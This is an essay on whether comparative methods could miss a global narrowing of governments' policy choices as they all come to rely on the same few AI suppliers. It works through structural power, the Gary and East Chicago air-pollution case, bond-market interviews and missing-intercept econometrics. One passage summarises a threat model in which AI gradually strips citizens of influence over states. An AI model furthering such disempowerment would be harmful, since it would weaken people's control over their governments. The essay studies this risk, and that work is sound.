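# Detecting a global narrowing of policy choice when every country relies on the same AI systems

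## Policy space and how comparison is used to measure it

Policy space is the set of policies that a government could adopt without consequences it considers unacceptable. It can be much smaller than what the law permits. A finance minister may have the legal power to tax capital more heavily, and a majority in parliament to pass the bill, but decide against it because she expects investors to move their money elsewhere. Political scientists and economists have studied such limits for decades, mostly in connection with business investment and international finance.

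A small number of companies supply the most capable AI systems. If nearly all governments came to rely on those systems at about the same time, and this reliance put some policies out of reach, policy space would narrow, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers might not notice. They normally estimate how tightly a constraint binds a government by finding another government, or an earlier period, without that constraint. If a change reached every country at once, no unaffected government would remain for comparison, only earlier periods.

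Such comparisons are routine. In *Perceptions of policy space should be more dynamic*, published in February 2026 by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking, Biagio Bossone defines policy space a little more narrowly, as the room that governments and central banks have to act without setting off adverse market reactions. He then asks why markets treat countries with similar debt, inflation and external positions differently. Mexico got time to adjust its policies gradually, while Brazil had to pay investors more for the risk of lending to it, even though its economy had not abruptly worsened. Similar debts cannot explain different treatment, so Bossone attributes the difference to credibility, roughly how far investors trust a government's plans to be coherent. This inference depends entirely on Mexico and Brazil having fared differently.

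### Influence that needs no lobbying

Some actors can limit a government's choices without lobbying or threatening it, because the government depends on what they supply. This influence is called structural power. In most of the literature, these actors supply investment. Kalaitzake (2022), in *Structural Power without Structure*, defines the concept as the capacity of business to influence policy indirectly, because private owners of capital make most investment decisions. AI providers supply a service instead of capital, so the concept applies to them only by analogy, and hardly anyone has yet tested whether the analogy holds.

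Structural power works through anticipated reactions, which are responses that a government expects and avoids by not proposing a policy. For example, officials consider a tax reform, predict that firms will invest less and that unemployment will rise, and drop the reform before anyone outside the ministry hears of it. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, points out that even expert economists may disagree about how a reform would affect investment, and that structural power is weak or irrelevant where policymakers expect no harm. A mistaken fear can have the same effect as a well-founded one. The definition of policy space therefore refers to costs that a government treats as prohibitive, whatever the actual costs would have been.

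Alongside structural power, Fairfield describes instrumental power, her term for business's capacity to engage in politics, for instance through the media or close ties to officials. The two can reinforce each other, since a media campaign may make officials worry about investment when they had not before. In a longer article, *Structural power in comparative political economy*, Fairfield (2017) argues that business shapes policy when either kind of power is strong, and does so more consistently when both are. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, an essay on a political science blog, stresses that a claim of structural power does not imply that the outcome is determined or the process automatic.

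Fairfield's main case is Chile, where business owners in the richest 1% received more than 22% of national income and paid an average effective tax rate of roughly 15%, compared with 24% in the United States in 2004. Business held what Fairfield calls an implicit veto over tax policy. Mass student protests in 2011 and 2012 broke that veto, and in 2014 President Michelle Bachelet proposed a sweeping tax reform. But no comparable movement pressed for the bill during negotiations, and business won important concessions. Comparing Chile before and after the protests suggests that the earlier lack of conflict over taxes reflected constraint rather than contentment, because it ended once a movement countered the power of business.

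### Gary and East Chicago

A policy that nobody proposes leaves no record of votes or vetoes, a problem that American political scientists long argued over. Robert Dahl had studied power in New Haven, Connecticut, by examining decisions the city actually made on matters such as schools and urban redevelopment, and had found that different people prevailed on different issues. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that a group also has power when it creates "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts" (quoted in *Lukes on power*, 2010). In *Power A Radical View*, first published in 1974, Lukes (2021) went further and argued that Dahl had looked only at groups that got into the political system and never at those that tried and failed.

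Nelson Polsby, defending Dahl, replied that every event has an infinity of alternatives that did not happen, and that an outsider who declares a few of them significant is likely to prejudice the result. Raymond Wolfinger, another defender, added that if a theory predicts that people left to themselves would make some demand, and they make none, then either somebody's power silenced them or the theory is wrong. Their silence alone does not show which explanation is correct.

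Lukes accepts that the difficulty is real but denies that it is fatal. Every claim that A has power over B contains a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened without the cause under study. In this case, the counterfactual is that B would have done something else without A. When there is open conflict, the counterfactual is clear because the loser has shown what he wanted. When there is none, the researcher has to find other grounds for the counterfactual and identify how A stopped B. Lukes's model for doing this is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971).

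Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. He first showed that neither the level of pollution nor the population's social characteristics fully explained the differences between cities. He then compared two equally polluted neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted to clean its air in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and still dominated, did not act until 1962.

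According to Crenson, U.S. Steel's reputation was enough to keep the issue from coming up for much of those thirteen years. When activists did raise it, the company would not take a position. One activist remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" he said. A fight would also have left a record for political scientists to study. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in, and even then U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

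Gary also had a strong party organization, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Crenson thought party machines had little interest in clean air because it does not yield the specific benefits they seek. Comparing only these two cities therefore cannot establish whether the company or the party caused the delay.

Crenson therefore turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended not to flourish where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally held it back too, except where industry had such a reputation. There, a strong party improved the issue's chances because it had a motive to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and an industry with a reputation for power. If the pattern held there, the party should have hastened the ordinance, which makes U.S. Steel a better explanation for the delay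 than the party. This is still a correlation among cities that differed in many ways, but it helps separate the party's effect from industry's, which the two-city comparison could not do.

Lukes gives several grounds for believing that Gary would have acted sooner without U.S. Steel. Hardly anyone disputes that people have an interest in not being poisoned. It is more than plausible that Gary's residents, with a choice and fuller information, would have preferred cleaner air, at least if they could keep their jobs. Comparable people in places where industry had less influence did choose cleaner air, or chose it with less difficulty.

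If U.S. Steel had dominated every American city, people would have had the same interest in not being poisoned, and it would be just as plausible that they preferred clean air. But East Chicago would not have acted in 1949, so nobody could say that Gary was thirteen years late. Wolfinger's objection would again apply in full, because a country where no city acts on smoke looks much like one where people do not mind it. Researchers might still find that the issue did slightly better in cities with one kind of party organization than in cities with another, and conclude that parties decide whether cities act on clean air. They could be right about every difference they measured and still miss the company's influence.

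Comparing Gary with its own past would not have helped, because U.S. Steel had been there since it built the town. John Stuart Mill described the same problem in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), in a passage that Lukes cites. Mill wrote that people might have known something definite about the natural differences between the sexes if there had been a society in which men did not control women, but there was none. Relief in Gary came partly from higher levels of government, whereas national governments have no comparable authority above them.

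### A comparison in four numbers

Crenson compared cities with one another. Researchers who also have data from before and after a change can use a stronger method called difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in the unaffected units from the change in the affected units over the same period. In a hypothetical case similar to those Crenson studied, a single company buys all the steel mills in one group of towns and stays out of a second group. Researchers count the clean-air proposals that reach the town councils in the five years before the purchase and the five years after.

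| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns the company entered | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Towns it stayed out of | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The towns that the company stayed out of are the control group, the cases without the cause being studied. They lost one proposal, presumably for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a recession or a loss of public interest. The method assumes that the other towns would also have lost one proposal without the purchase. Those towns had an observed starting point, or baseline, of 12 proposals, so their counterfactual is 12 − 1 = 11. They ended with 7, so the estimated effect of the purchase is 7 − 11 = −4. Subtracting the control group's change from theirs gives the same figure: −5 − (−1) = −4.

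The two groups start at different levels, which the method allows. A lasting difference between them, such as a party machine that existed in one group both before and after the purchase, cancels out when the researchers look at changes. The method does assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the company had stayed away from both. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually support it by checking that the two groups moved together in earlier years.

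The method also requires a control group that is free of the cause, and this condition matters more for AI. Suppose that councillors in the second group of towns saw what happened next door, feared that the company might come to them next, and kept one proposal off the agenda for that reason. Then the −1 was itself an anticipated reaction to the company. The true effect in the towns that the company entered was −5, but the method still gives −4 because it counts the missing proposal as background change. The subtraction removes more of the company's influence as that influence spreads further into the control group.

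### What the bond investors told Mosley

Similar questions arose about whole countries in the 1990s, when capital could move freely across most rich countries' borders. Many scholars thought that financial markets had left social democratic governments very little room to choose their own policies. Layna Mosley, then a graduate student, asked in a seminar whether anyone had evidence that investors held the views this account attributed to them. She tested the account in *Room to Move* (2000), which examines the government bond market in developed democracies, where investors set the price of government borrowing.

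Mosley first analysed statistically what determines interest rates across countries and over time. If investors punish a policy, governments that adopt it should pay more to borrow than governments that do not, other things being equal. She also interviewed the investors. Looking back on the article, Mosley (2019) described how she wrote to institutional investors by post, met with them from January to June 1997, mainly in London and Frankfurt, and held a second round of interviews in the autumn of 1998, just after the Asian financial crisis.

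She found that rich democracies faced strong pressure from investors, but only over a few large indicators, such as inflation and the government deficit as a share of the economy. Investors did not care how governments divided their spending, so governments kept their autonomy there. A government could shift spending from defence to pensions with little to fear from the bond market, but it had a good deal to fear if it wanted a much larger deficit. A single score for a country's policy space would hide this difference between how freely a government can borrow and how freely it can divide its spending.

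Mosley acknowledges that her interviews had weaknesses. Not everyone replied to her letters. She took notes instead of recording, partly because she worried that a recorder would change the conversation, and she has said that she would now report more about who agreed to meet her and who did not. The result is more solid because the interviews and the statistics agreed even though they are open to different errors. Investors may misdescribe their own habits, but the interest rates do not depend on those descriptions and do not directly show what investors were thinking.

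### The argument, and its first premise

The worry about AI can now take the form of an argument.

1. Estimates of policy space rest on variation, between places or periods that face a constraint to different degrees.
2. Governments' reliance on AI is becoming common to nearly all of them, and at about the same time.
3. What is common to all cases cancels out of comparisons between them.

Therefore comparison could miss a global narrowing of policy space.

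The conclusion is only about detection. Someone could accept it and still believe that AI has widened governments' choices, because a worldwide widening would cancel out in the same way. The first premise is a claim about how researchers come to know things, and Mosley's work is a good test of it. The second is a factual claim about who uses which systems. The third is arithmetic, which the example of the steel towns has already partly illustrated.

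The premise is too strong as it stands, because interviews can reveal a constraint even when there is no unconstrained country for comparison. Scholars dispute how far anyone can study a uniform constraint without variation, but an investor who says he watches the deficit and ignores the split between pensions and schools has described a constraint at first hand. Similarly, even if U.S. Steel had dominated every city in America, the activist in Gary could still have told Crenson about the executives who nodded and did nothing.

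Interviews can show that a constraint exists and what it covers, but they are poor at showing how much it limits a government's choices. The investors Mosley interviewed could name the indicators they followed, but to estimate how much a worse deficit adds to a government's borrowing costs, she needed countries and years with different deficits. The interviews also drew on some variation, because investors in government bonds spend their careers comparing borrowers. Early in the fieldwork, Mosley began to look at how their way of judging a country changed with its creditworthiness. People who had dealt with only one kind of government might have had much less to tell her.

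A further problem with applying Mosley's method to AI is that officials may not know which options they have lost. Mosley could ask investors because the constraint consisted of their reactions, and they knew more or less what those were. If governments drop policies because they fear losing an AI service, it seems feasible to ask the officials who dropped them. But policy choice can also narrow without anyone being afraid. An official may ask an AI system for housing options and get a list of five that omits a sixth her predecessor would have considered. As far as she knows, she has given nothing up, so she can't tell an interviewer about the sixth option. Her predecessor could mention it, so officials who did the job before AI arrived are valuable witnesses for as long as they can be found.

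The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Researchers need variation to estimate the size of a constraint or to find one that the people under it have not noticed. When officials can feel and describe a constraint, researchers can start by asking them about it.

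## How far governments rely on the same AI systems

The second premise is that nearly all governments are coming to rely on AI, and at about the same time. This raises four separate questions: how many governments rely on AI, how heavily they rely on it, how many different suppliers they use, and how close together they started.

A narrowing of policy choices would be hardest to detect if many governments relied deeply on the same few AI suppliers from about the same date. If every government used AI only to take minutes, their shared reliance would probably be harmless. If half the world's governments bought from American companies and half from Chinese ones, the two halves might lose different options, and researchers could compare them. If all governments ended up equally dependent but some got there ten years before the rest, the latecomers would show for ten years what governments do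 without AI. The evidence that governments share such deep reliance on the same suppliers, starting at about the same time, is uneven.

### Counting deals and flagged sentences

Countries' deals with AI companies are easier to count than their use of AI systems. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief for Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, collects public announcements of projects that companies market to countries as a way to control their own AI. As of June 2026, it listed 25 countries where Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had led or supported the building of "AI factories", Nvidia's term for ready-made AI data centres. It also listed 18 initiatives under OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which OpenAI adapts its models to local languages and needs and helps to finance local data centres.

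Neither figure measures how many governments rely on AI. The researchers included an Nvidia project only if the company or its partners called it an AI factory, and a ministry that only pays for chatbot subscriptions would not appear. On the other hand, Nvidia's local partner is often a telecommunications company, and six of the 18 OpenAI initiatives deal only with education. Officials probably use AI for something in well over 25 governments, but the number of governments that would struggle to make policy without it is unknown and may be small.

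Early government use of AI was limited, at least in Britain. In 2025 the FDA, a trade union for senior civil servants, surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers, and Civil Service World reported the results in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* Nearly two in three had used AI personally, but nine in ten of those said they used it only for basic administrative tasks, such as managing meetings. Only about one manager in fifteen, then, had used it for anything more. These figures are dated, because AI systems improved a great deal over the following year. Managers may also have been reluctant to report more substantial uses, such as having a chatbot draft their advice to a minister.

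Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for traces of AI in what governments publish instead of relying on self-reports. They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, including the US Army journal *Military Review*, White House releases on science policy, and documents from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's rules for AI services. They ran the documents through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. For 2021, before chatbots were widely available, the detector flagged almost nothing. The flagged share rose from 2024 onwards, and by early 2026 averaged 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones. The plausible ranges are wide, at 2% to 12% for China and 1% to 11% for the United States, and only four of the ten sources showed statistically significant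 signs of AI writing.

In the United States, signs of AI-written text came mostly from publications at some distance from policymaking. *Military Review* had a share of 10%, while the White House releases and AI-related notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed none. In China, the Cyberspace Administration itself had one of the higher shares, at 13%. These figures come from Pangram, a detector that can make mistakes and has had few independent tests on Chinese text. Pangram also helped fund the study.

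*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 5.8% of .gov pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. Only American public bodies can use .gov addresses.

These methods all measure writing, which is a poor guide to who did the thinking. An official might ask an AI system for five housing options, choose one and write the memo herself, and the detector would find nothing. Another might work out a policy with colleagues over several months and have the system tidy the press release, which the detector could then flag. Governments may not have better records of how they use AI. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that, according to a freedom-of-information response, the British defence ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify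 what AI generates.

The evidence of sameness is clearer for timing. The Chinese and American documents both go from almost no AI text in 2021 to a visible share after 2024. Nvidia launched its sovereignty initiatives in February 2024. OpenAI for Countries began in May 2025 and had its 18 initiatives under way about a year later. Two large countries cannot represent nearly 200, but if the others followed a similar course, most governments will have started using AI within a few years of one another.

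### Ten tools out of eleven

Ten of the eleven AI tools in Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across the government, ran on US models, according to a freedom-of-information response from November 2026. The figure doesn't show whether those ten tools ran on one company's models or several companies'. For a government that fears losing access, the country may matter more than the company, because Washington has authority over all the US companies.

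The cloud services that the models run on are also concentrated in a few companies. Stan (2026) writes in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every British public body depends on the big American cloud companies, which rent out computing for AI and much else. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS among the few large providers on which the public sector depends, and said the government seemed "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence.

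Many governments want to be less dependent on foreign AI companies, and companies now sell them "sovereign AI", a loose term for systems over which a country has more control. Meinhardt and colleagues examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer under that label and concluded that the offers "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence on these companies". In France, for example, the defence and technology group Thales holds a majority of S3NS, a cloud company that aims to keep data under European law and out of reach of American authorities. But S3NS runs on Google's technology, so a French ministry that uses it gains legal protection for its data but still needs Google.

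National models have a similar limit. Companies in Brazil, Nigeria, Kazakhstan and elsewhere offer models for local languages, but usually build them by adapting an American open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) so that others can run and modify it. Stanford's institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and James Landay, who worked on the brief, is a consultant to Google. Those ties would, if anything, have encouraged a more favourable conclusion.

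China is the largest exception to American supply. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) cites independent assessments that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American models by mid-2026. That gap may hardly matter for advice on housing or pensions, so a government willing to use Chinese models has a substitute. Many of these models are also open-weight, so a government can run a copy on its own machines that the developer cannot take back.

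*Visions of Sovereign AI*, by Brause and Mulani, compares 12 countries and blocs across six parts of the AI supply chain, including chips, data and models. It rates the United States and China as fully sovereign, South Korea and Japan as partly so, and Israel and Singapore as largely dependent. South Korea is trying to become more sovereign, and has chosen five teams to build models with public funding and computing power.

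Independence may also cost less than governments assume. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes experiments with AI public services that ran on an organization's own premises, without a global provider and on a modest budget. The experiments show that a government could do this, but not how many will. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments regularly practise switching security-critical work from the leading commercial models to open-weight models run domestically. A ministry that had practised this successfully would have less reason to fear its supplier.

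Governments can also use several suppliers at once. Cambridge's Bennett School (2025) warned that British departments increasingly deploy AI through a single foreign vendor's platform. By contrast, Redbox, an AI tool the British government built for its officials, let users switch between models, according to *Redbox*, a description by Britain's science and technology ministry (DSIT). More than 6,000 people eventually had access to it, but the government has since retired it. Microsoft's Copilot has reached officials as part of Office subscriptions their departments already had, according to Civil Service World.

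### A second model as a second opinion

Using several suppliers protects a government if it loses one of them, but it prevents uniform advice only if the suppliers' models make different recommendations.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much models differ by comparing their mistakes. They used two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032. For each pair of models, they counted only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. On the 71-model leaderboard, every question had three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would pick the same one a third of the time. The tested models did so 60% of the time. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten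 options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company had more errors in common, but more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, suppliers' models will grow more alike as they improve. However, sharing more errors than random choice would produce is weak evidence of similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. People who sit the same exam also make the same mistakes.

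Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with up to 20 employers, each of which used an AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer picked its model at random from a varied set, around 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject. Similarly, 20 ministries that consulted different models might all leave out the same policy option, sometimes because it is a bad one.

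Officials may not gain much by consulting several models at once. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models' legal knowledge and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

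Those questions had right answers, which most policy questions lack. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' responses to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. It converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Responses from the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were about as similar to those from OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those from another Chinese model (0.82). If policy advice followed the same pattern, a government that switched from an American supplier to a Chinese one would get nearly the same advice.

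Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for responses to unrelated requests, which are around 0.11. But two responses to the same request share a subject and often a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues reported for different models. Part of the effect remained, since the original responses scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

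The two teams agree that models gave very similar answers when asked for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. People might well choose the river too, but neither team collected human answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues cite, compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses were much more alike than the people's. However, Schaeffer and colleagues reliably got more varied responses by changing the prompt, which officials can also do.

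*AI Financial Advice* (2026) studied household financial advice, which is closer to what a ministry might ask for. When the researchers repeated their requests with other models, the advice followed very similar patterns and implied similar attitudes to risk and to the future.

None of these tests asked models to list policy options for a government. Anyone who ran such a test would also need to know how varied the options were before AI. They may not have varied much, because finance ministries have long listened to the same international bodies and their economists have often read the same textbooks.

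### Fear, sameness and lost skill

Present evidence supports the second premise better on the timing of reliance and the small number of suppliers than on the depth of use. But governments' use of AI could deepen quickly. Reliance could then narrow their policy choices if they feared losing access to AI, all got the same advice, or lost the staff and skill to do without it.

A government may drop a policy because it expects its AI supplier, or the supplier's own government, to cut off the service in response, much as it may drop one because it expects investors to react badly. Many countries are hedging against the chance that the US government will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In June 2026 a US government order suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, as reported in Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic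 models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026). Hedging does not itself show a narrowing, which would consist of policies that governments gave up. A clear case would be a finance ministry that shelved a tax on technology companies because it could not risk losing its AI service. This would be less likely if the ministry had a second supplier under another country's laws or ran an open-weight model itself.

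Governments can receive the same advice even if they aren't acting out of fear or relying on a foreign supplier. Twenty governments could each own a model, run it in their own capitals, and still receive the same five housing options. Sovereign AI would do little to prevent this if the local models were all adapted from the same American ones. The effect on officials' options depends heavily on when they consult the model, because if they have already drawn up their own list, its suggestions can only add to it.

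The loss of staff and skill would take longer. A ministry might stop hiring economists to work out the effects of tax reforms because an AI system does it faster. After some years, the ministry could properly consider only the reforms that the system handles well, and few of its remaining staff would notice a bad estimate. If the ministry were cut off from the system, a spare model would restore the service but not the lost staff and skill.

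Chad Bond, a director at the technology supplier Zaizi, says in Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up big IT* (2025) that the British government broke the hold of a few large IT contractors but then came to depend on the big cloud companies. He says the internal capability it needed "was never built up". As a supplier, Bond has an interest in the subject, and he was talking about digital staff, whose skills are easier to hire back than a policy team's knowledge of past reforms.

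### The same use, with opposite effects

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over that work, states could keep functioning while people gradually lose influence over them, even if no AI system seizes power and no one plans it.

This claim is about who controls a government, which is separate from how many policies the government can choose from. A state that no longer needed its citizens' cooperation might have more policies to choose from than before, and might choose ones they would hate. Replacing a civil servant with AI raises both concerns, because it could remove someone who might have thought of a sixth housing option and who might also have refused to carry out an unlawful order.

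Rising use of AI in government is not in itself evidence that policy choice is narrowing, because adoption figures do not distinguish use that gives people more power from use that takes it away. For example, two ministries might each send an AI system a thousand questions a week. In one, economists use it to estimate the cost of reforms they never had the staff to examine, and ministers see more options than before. In the other, a shrinking team asks the system which reforms to consider and passes on the answer. The adoption figures are identical, but policy choice has probably widened in the first ministry and may have narrowed in the second.

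The same objection applies to figures on dependence, because a government can rely heavily on one supplier and still adopt every policy it would have adopted otherwise. Even a complete list of governments and their AI suppliers would not show whether reliance had narrowed any government's policy choices. To tell, researchers would need to know at what stage officials turned to AI, what options they had beforehand, and whether they dropped any for fear of losing the service.

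## Why an effect common to all countries drops out of comparisons

The third premise is that whatever is common to all cases cancels out of comparisons between them. Since this is arithmetic, an invented example can test it. Suppose that researchers have a fixed list of 40 housing policies and can count how many of them each government seriously considers. Call that number S. Suppose they can also score each country's own reliance on AI, r, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and that R is the average of those scores across the world. In the example, the true relationship is:

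S = 30 − 5r − 10R

Without AI anywhere, r and R are both zero and every government considers 30 of the 40 options. It has ruled out the other ten for reasons unrelated to AI, such as cost. A government that comes to rely completely on AI loses five options through its own reliance. As the world comes to rely on AI, every government loses up to ten others, even if it hardly uses AI itself. These numbers are made up, and nobody has yet measured the real ones.

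The 10R term makes Portugal's choices depend on how much countries like Peru use AI, which needs some justification. As long as many governments do without the big AI providers, other firms can stay in business by serving them, and a government that falls out with its provider can switch to one of those firms. Once nearly every government uses the big providers, the other firms may close. Governments also copy one another's policies, so if AI has led every other country to drop some kind of rent control, Portugal has no working example to point to. A provider with 150 governments as customers would also be hurt less by losing one than a provider with three would. But the term could have the opposite sign, for instance if wide use attracted more suppliers and made it easier to switch between them.

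### Four groups of countries

Suppose the world consists of four equal groups of countries, with reliance of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average, R, is 0.7, so every country loses seven options because of the world's reliance.

| Own reliance (r) | Lost through own reliance | Lost through the world's reliance | Options considered (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
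| 1.0 | 5 | 7 | 18 |

The average government considers 19.5 options instead of the 30 it would have considered without AI, a loss of 10.5. Researchers see only the outer two columns, where each extra 0.2 of reliance is associated with one fewer option. They correctly estimate that going from no reliance to complete reliance removes five options. They then multiply five by the average reliance of 0.7 and conclude that AI has removed 3.5 options for the average government, which is a third of the actual loss.

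The slope of five is a relative effect, the part of an effect that differs between more and less exposed countries. The seven options that every country lost are a common effect. If the researchers extended their line to zero reliance, they would predict that a country without AI considers 23 options. That prediction would be almost exactly right for a single country that gave up AI while the others kept it, but too low for a world without AI, where each country would consider 30.

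If every country had a reliance of 0.7, they would all consider 19.5 options and there would be no slope to estimate. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same problem in medicine in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). He argued that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a cause, studies that compare sick people with healthy ones will miss it and find only what makes some people more susceptible. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers using such studies would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease.

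Rose advised looking at other populations or at changes over time. In Scotland, where all the water was soft, no link was visible between soft water and local death rates from heart disease, but one appeared when researchers looked at the whole United Kingdom. Researchers who study the whole world's reliance on AI cannot expand their comparison to a larger area.

The common effect cancels out completely only if it is the same everywhere. Suppose the world's reliance on the same AI systems removed five options from countries with large civil services and nine from countries with small ones, instead of seven from each. Comparing the two groups would reveal the difference of four but miss the loss of five common to both.

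### What a period effect absorbs

Researchers who also had figures from before AI would probably use a panel regression, a statistical model of many countries over several periods. The model includes a constant for each country, which accounts for lasting differences between countries, and a constant for each period, called the period effect, which applies to every country. If a worldwide recession made governments more cautious in the same years that they adopted AI, researchers who left out the period effect would wrongly attribute that caution to AI.

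Suppose such a recession led every government to consider four fewer options. The four groups all started with 30 options and now consider 17, 16, 15 and 14. Their losses of 13, 14, 15 and 16 still rise by one for each extra 0.2 of reliance, so the regression again gives the correct slope of five. It attributes the remaining loss of 11 options in every group to the period. Seven of the 11 came from the world's reliance on AI and four from the recession, but the researchers can't separate the two with this data. If they instead dropped the period effect and attributed the whole average loss of 14.5 options to AI, they would overstate AI's effect by four options.

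Moll (2021), in *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general form of the problem:

y = α + βx + γX + ε

Here y is the outcome in one region, x is the strength of the cause there, X is the average of x over all regions, and ε covers everything else. In any one period, X is the same for every region, so a regression with period effects combines γX with the constant α and estimates only β. But if x rises by one unit in every region, the total effect is β + γ. In the 40-option example, β is −5 and γ is −10, so the total effect is −15, and an average reliance of 0.7 removes 10.5 options.

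Economists call this the missing intercept problem, because the comparison gives them the slope of a line but not the height where it starts. The missing part can be positive or negative. In an extreme case that Moll describes, government spending does nothing for the regions that receive a lot of it and harms the regions that receive little. The high-spending regions would do better in a comparison, and researchers who applied that difference to the whole country would wrongly conclude that spending had made it richer.

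Choosing better comparison countries would not reveal an effect common to all of them. *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (Albrecht, 2025) describes research on airline mergers, which usually compares routes that both merging airlines flew with routes that only one of them flew. A simple comparison suggested that mergers had cut fares by 4% to 8%. When the researchers reweighted the comparison routes so that their pre-merger fares moved like those on the shared routes, the estimated cut disappeared. The reweighting corrected one error, but it could not reveal a change in fares that the merger had caused across the whole network. Researchers on AI could likewise find two groups of countries whose policy choices had changed in the same way for decades, and still miss the seven options that both had lost.

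### The stimulus cheques of 2008

Economists have tried to recover the missing intercept because they often want to know a policy's effect on the whole economy. In 2008, the US government sent households cheques to encourage spending. By comparing households, researchers estimated that people spent about 50 cents of each extra dollar at first and another 20 cents in the following quarter. But the cheques could also have changed prices, wages, jobs and future taxes for everyone, including people who received nothing, and a comparison between households leaves out these effects.

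Wolf (2023), in *The Missing Intercept*, proposes to fill the gap with evidence on government purchases. Their effects should spread through the economy in the same way as those of the cheques, and economists can estimate their total effect. Household and government spending both add to the demand for goods, and under certain conditions a dollar of either has the same knock-on effects. Wolf calls this demand equivalence. The total effect of the cheques on consumption is then the extra spending found by comparing households, plus the effect of a matching rise in government purchases on consumption.

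The conditions are strict. Households and the government must buy the same goods and borrow at the same interest rate. The cheques must not make people want to work less, or wages must be too rigid for that to matter. Government purchases must also follow the same path over time as households' extra spending, lead to the same future taxes, and take place in similar economic conditions, with the same response from the central bank.

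Studies of government purchases mostly find that an extra dollar raises national output by about a dollar, which leaves private consumption roughly unchanged. Wolf therefore concludes that the missing intercept for the 2008 cheques was close to zero, and that the households' own extra spending was close to the total effect. He also tested the method on simulated economies that break his conditions. The method nearly always overstated the total effect, but in his main simulation the largest error was a little over 3% of the peak response.

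To do the same for AI, researchers would need another kind of worldwide dependence that limits governments in the same way. Dependence on dollar payments might stand in for the fear of losing access to AI, because the US government can restrict access to both. But a payment system doesn't give policy advice, so it could not stand in for the effect of identical advice. Advice that many finance ministries took from the same international bodies might be a better match for that effect.

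Either stand-in would be much weaker than Wolf's. He could draw on decades of separate changes in government spending, some short-lived and some lasting, and choose those that best matched the cheques. Worldwide dependence on the dollar has not risen and fallen often enough to offer such a choice. Researchers would also have to know how many policies this dependence had ruled out in total, and if nearly every country depends on the dollar, that estimate has a missing intercept too, because comparing countries would miss the effect they share.

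### Virginia and Wisconsin

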